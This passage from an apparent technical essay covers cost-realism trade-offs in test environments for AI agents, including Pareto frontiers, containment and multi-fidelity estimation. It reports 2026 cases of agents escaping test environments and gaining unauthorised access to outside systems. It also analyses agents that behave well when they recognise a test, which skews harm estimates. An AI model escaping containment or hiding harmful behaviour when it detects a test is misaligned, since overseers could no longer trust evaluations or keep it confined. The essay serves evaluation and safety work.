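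A weighted score can miss a design on the Pareto frontier, because the frontier formed by a list of actual designs need not be convex. Suppose a tester scores each simulated office by its weeks of work plus w times its gap, where a lower score is better. The office with a scripted database beats the text-only office only if w is above 1.25, and it beats the full copy only if w is below 0.8, so no value of w gives it the best score. Running half the episodes in each of the other two designs would give a gap of at most 5.5 points, but the tester would have to build both, which takes 11 weeks. The tester can find the scripted-database office by setting a limit instead of a weight, for example by looking for the smallest gap achievable in six weeks.

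Real tests also have more than two objectives. Besides cost and the gap in the probability of harm, a tester may care about detectability, interpretability and whether the environment can contain the agent. Some of these objectives conflict even when the simplification loses nothing, as Rosas and colleagues found for efficiency and interpretability.

With more objectives, a frontier excludes fewer designs. If 100 designs have independent random scores, about five are on the frontier when there are two objectives, and about 44 when there are five. Real objectives are often correlated, which lowers the count for five objectives, but a tester can still expect many candidates.

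### Containment

Containment means keeping an agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. It became a public issue in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. According to *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office found the companies' first documents insufficient and asked for more information on their safety procedures, external evaluations and monitoring. In early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

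Containment often conflicts with realism. Many deployed agents use the internet, so an agent may recognise a test by the lack of a connection, but a live connection gives it a way out of the test environment. Simplification can help. For example, if an agent uploads malicious code to a simulated software library, nobody outside the test will install it.

A weighted sum is a bad way to handle containment, because enough savings elsewhere could make up for an escape. It is safer to limit the probability of any escape across the whole series of runs. If each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape, a series of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of at least one. A tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that a harm rate is below 0.1%. Testers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a financial one, to limit the number of runs in their most realistic environment.

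### Combining cheap and expensive runs

A tester doesn't have to choose a single point on the frontier. Multi-fidelity estimation combines many runs in a cheap environment with a few in an expensive one. The tester draws a set of scenarios at random, runs all of them in the cheap environment, and runs some of them in the expensive one as well. The estimate is

average expensive score + α · (average cheap score over all scenarios − average cheap score over the paired scenarios).

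If the paired scenarios happen to be more dangerous than usual, their average score in the compressed environment will tend to be above the average for all scenarios, and the second term lowers the estimate to correct for this. For any fixed α, the estimate is right on average even if the compressed environment is biased. Badithela and colleagues' correction for robot simulators is the case α = 1.

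The best α is the correlation ρ between the two scores times the ratio of the full environment's standard deviation to the compressed environment's. If compressed runs take no compute, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from full runs alone, so any nonzero correlation helps. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, the best α reduces the variance by up to 16%, whereas α = 1 raises it by 20% if the two scores have equal variances.

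Cheap runs do cost something, so the tester also has to choose the mix. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the formulas. If an expensive run costs w times as much as a cheap one and ρ is positive, the best number of cheap runs for each expensive run is

√(w · ρ² / (1 − ρ²)).

The variance, as a fraction of what the same budget would achieve with expensive runs alone, is then

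(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ/√w)².

With a cost ratio of 100 and a correlation of 0.9, the best mix is about 21 cheap runs for each expensive one, which reduces the variance to 28% of what the same budget would give with expensive runs alone. For example, 100 expensive runs and 2,065 cheap ones would be as precise as 436 expensive runs, for just over a quarter of the cost. Making fewer expensive runs also reduces the risk of an escape. If the expensive environment has a 0.1% chance of an escape per run and the cheap one has none, the probability of at least one escape falls from 35% to 10%.

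The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.3, the best mix is about three low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run, and the variance is still 97% of what the same budget would give with high-fidelity runs alone. Below about 0.2, the tester should use only high-fidelity runs.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much simulation can reduce the real-world testing needed for driving and for a four-legged robot. One driving experiment used 138 real intersection scenes, each paired with a simulated copy, and 781 further simulated scenes. The correlation between the real and simulated results was above 0.9, and using simulation cut the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real scenes.

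The method also works between two simulators. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues combined a driving simulation that needs little compute, in which other road users follow fixed paths, with one that needs more, in which they react. For one measure of driving error, the two simulations' results had a correlation of 0.79, and the method cut the number of runs needed in the more demanding simulation from 715 to 350. This is closer to the situation of people testing language-model agents, who often have several simulations but no safe way to test in the real environment.

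By contrast, simulation barely helped with the four-legged robot. The correlation between its simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and 600 simulated trials reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 real trials, so the variance fell by only about 6% overall.

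More simulation cannot make up for a weak correlation. In Badithela and colleagues' experiment with a correlation of 0.59, running more than about 500 simulations did not help further. Even with a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation, 19% of the variance remains.

### Estimating the correlation

The formulas assume the tester knows the correlation, but usually the tester has to estimate it from a pilot study. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) reports that engineers have reduced variance with low-fidelity models whose correlation was as low as 0.38. With a single low-fidelity model, that correlation could lower the variance by 14% at most, so a small error in the estimate could change whether the low-fidelity runs are worth doing.

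A tester who measures several harms at once has more to estimate. Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest*, replace α with a matrix, so that each low-fidelity score can help predict every high-fidelity one. An agent's false reports in a low-fidelity environment might help predict its deletions in a high-fidelity one. With unlimited pilot data, the full matrix is at least as good as a separate correction for each harm. But a matrix for 20 harms has 400 entries, and Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a matrix was unstable with 21 outputs and 100 pilot samples. In other work they cite, similar estimators did worse than high-fidelity runs alone when there were few pilot samples. Dai and colleagues found that the best form of correction depends on how much pilot data there is.

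Rare harms make the correlation harder to estimate. If an agent does harm in 1% of scenarios, 100 pilot pairs have a 37% chance of containing no harm in the expensive environment, and the tester then couldn't estimate the correlation at all. A tester can fill the pilot with dangerous scenarios and reweight the results, as in importance sampling. Luo and colleagues note that their method covers average performance and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

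### When the agent recognises the cheap environment

Cheap environments are usually easier to detect, and an agent that behaves well whenever it detects one weakens the correlation between its behaviour there and in the expensive environment. Suppose an agent does harm in 20% of a set of dangerous scenarios in the expensive environment. If it never detects the cheap environment, it does harm equally often there, and the correlation between harm in the two environments is 0.9. Of 1,000 scenarios, 184 would then lead to harm in both environments and 32 in only one. The table shows what happens if the agent instead detects the cheap environment in a random share of runs and does no harm in those, again with a cost ratio of 100.

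| Cheap runs the agent recognises | Correlation | Best number of cheap runs per expensive run | Variance at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 21 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 7.5 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 2.7 | 98% |
| All | Undefined | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the cheap environment always gives the same result, so its runs give no information about the agent's behaviour. A tester who kept to the planned mix of 21 to 1 would waste 17% of the budget and get a variance 21% higher than with expensive runs alone. The estimate would still be right on average for the expensive environment, whereas a tester who used only the cheap environment would conclude that the agent never does harm.

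A low correlation can occur even when an agent hasn't detected that it is being tested. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 for a robot policy because the simulator could not predict small differences in real performance. To tell which cause is responsible, a tester could remove suspected signs of a test from the compressed environment and see whether the correlation rises.

A high correlation can also be misleading. Suppose the agent recognises both environments as tests in the same half of the scenarios, and does no harm in those. Its measured rate of harm falls from 20% to 10% in each environment, and the correlation rises slightly, to 0.91, because the two environments agree on more scenarios. The tester would get a precise estimate that is half the true rate. The robot and real-road experiments ruled out this error because their expensive runs took place in the real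 world. For severe harms by language-model agents, the expensive environment is usually another test, which the agent may also recognise.

The method could still improve existing audits. A refined audit by Ahlqvist and colleagues takes about 31 model calls per turn instead of one. If its total cost is also 31 times as high, adding ordinary audits is worthwhile only if harm in the two kinds of audit correlates above about 0.35 across scenarios. A tester can measure this correlation by running both kinds of audit from the same set of instructions, but a pilot on harmless tasks would not be enough, as with paired trials.

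### How far to rely on a frontier

The main argument for frontiers is that they let testers reject bad designs without first agreeing on how much each objective matters. In work by Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, repeated refinement made audits more realistic but caused them to drift from their purpose. Combining refinement with a choice among several drafts improved realism more slowly but kept the audits closer to their instructions, so the researchers used such combinations for their main comparisons. They based that choice on measurements of cost, realism and adherence to the instructions, and did not need a theory of information.

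In the same work, longer audits and refined audits cost about the same, and neither kind was better at both being realistic and drawing out alarming behaviour. The choice between them depends on whether the model games its tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely appear to, but a frontier cannot show whether a particular model does.

A measured frontier includes only the designs that someone has tried. In coding scenarios, combining refinement with the real program that developers use made audits more realistic than either method alone, for every model tested. Testers who had compared only the separate methods would have missed this more realistic design. The frontier can also shift when a new model is better at detecting tests.

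The strongest objection to choosing an environment from a Pareto frontier is that nobody can directly measure the gap in the probability of severe harm. Testers have to plot a substitute, such as realism, and a design can score well on it while the gap remains large. Frontiers are therefore better for rejecting designs than for showing that the chosen one is safe to rely on.

Choosing the best-looking point also exaggerates its quality. Suppose 20 designs all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, each measured with a standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will average only 1.3 points. The tester should measure the chosen design again with new runs before relying on that figure.
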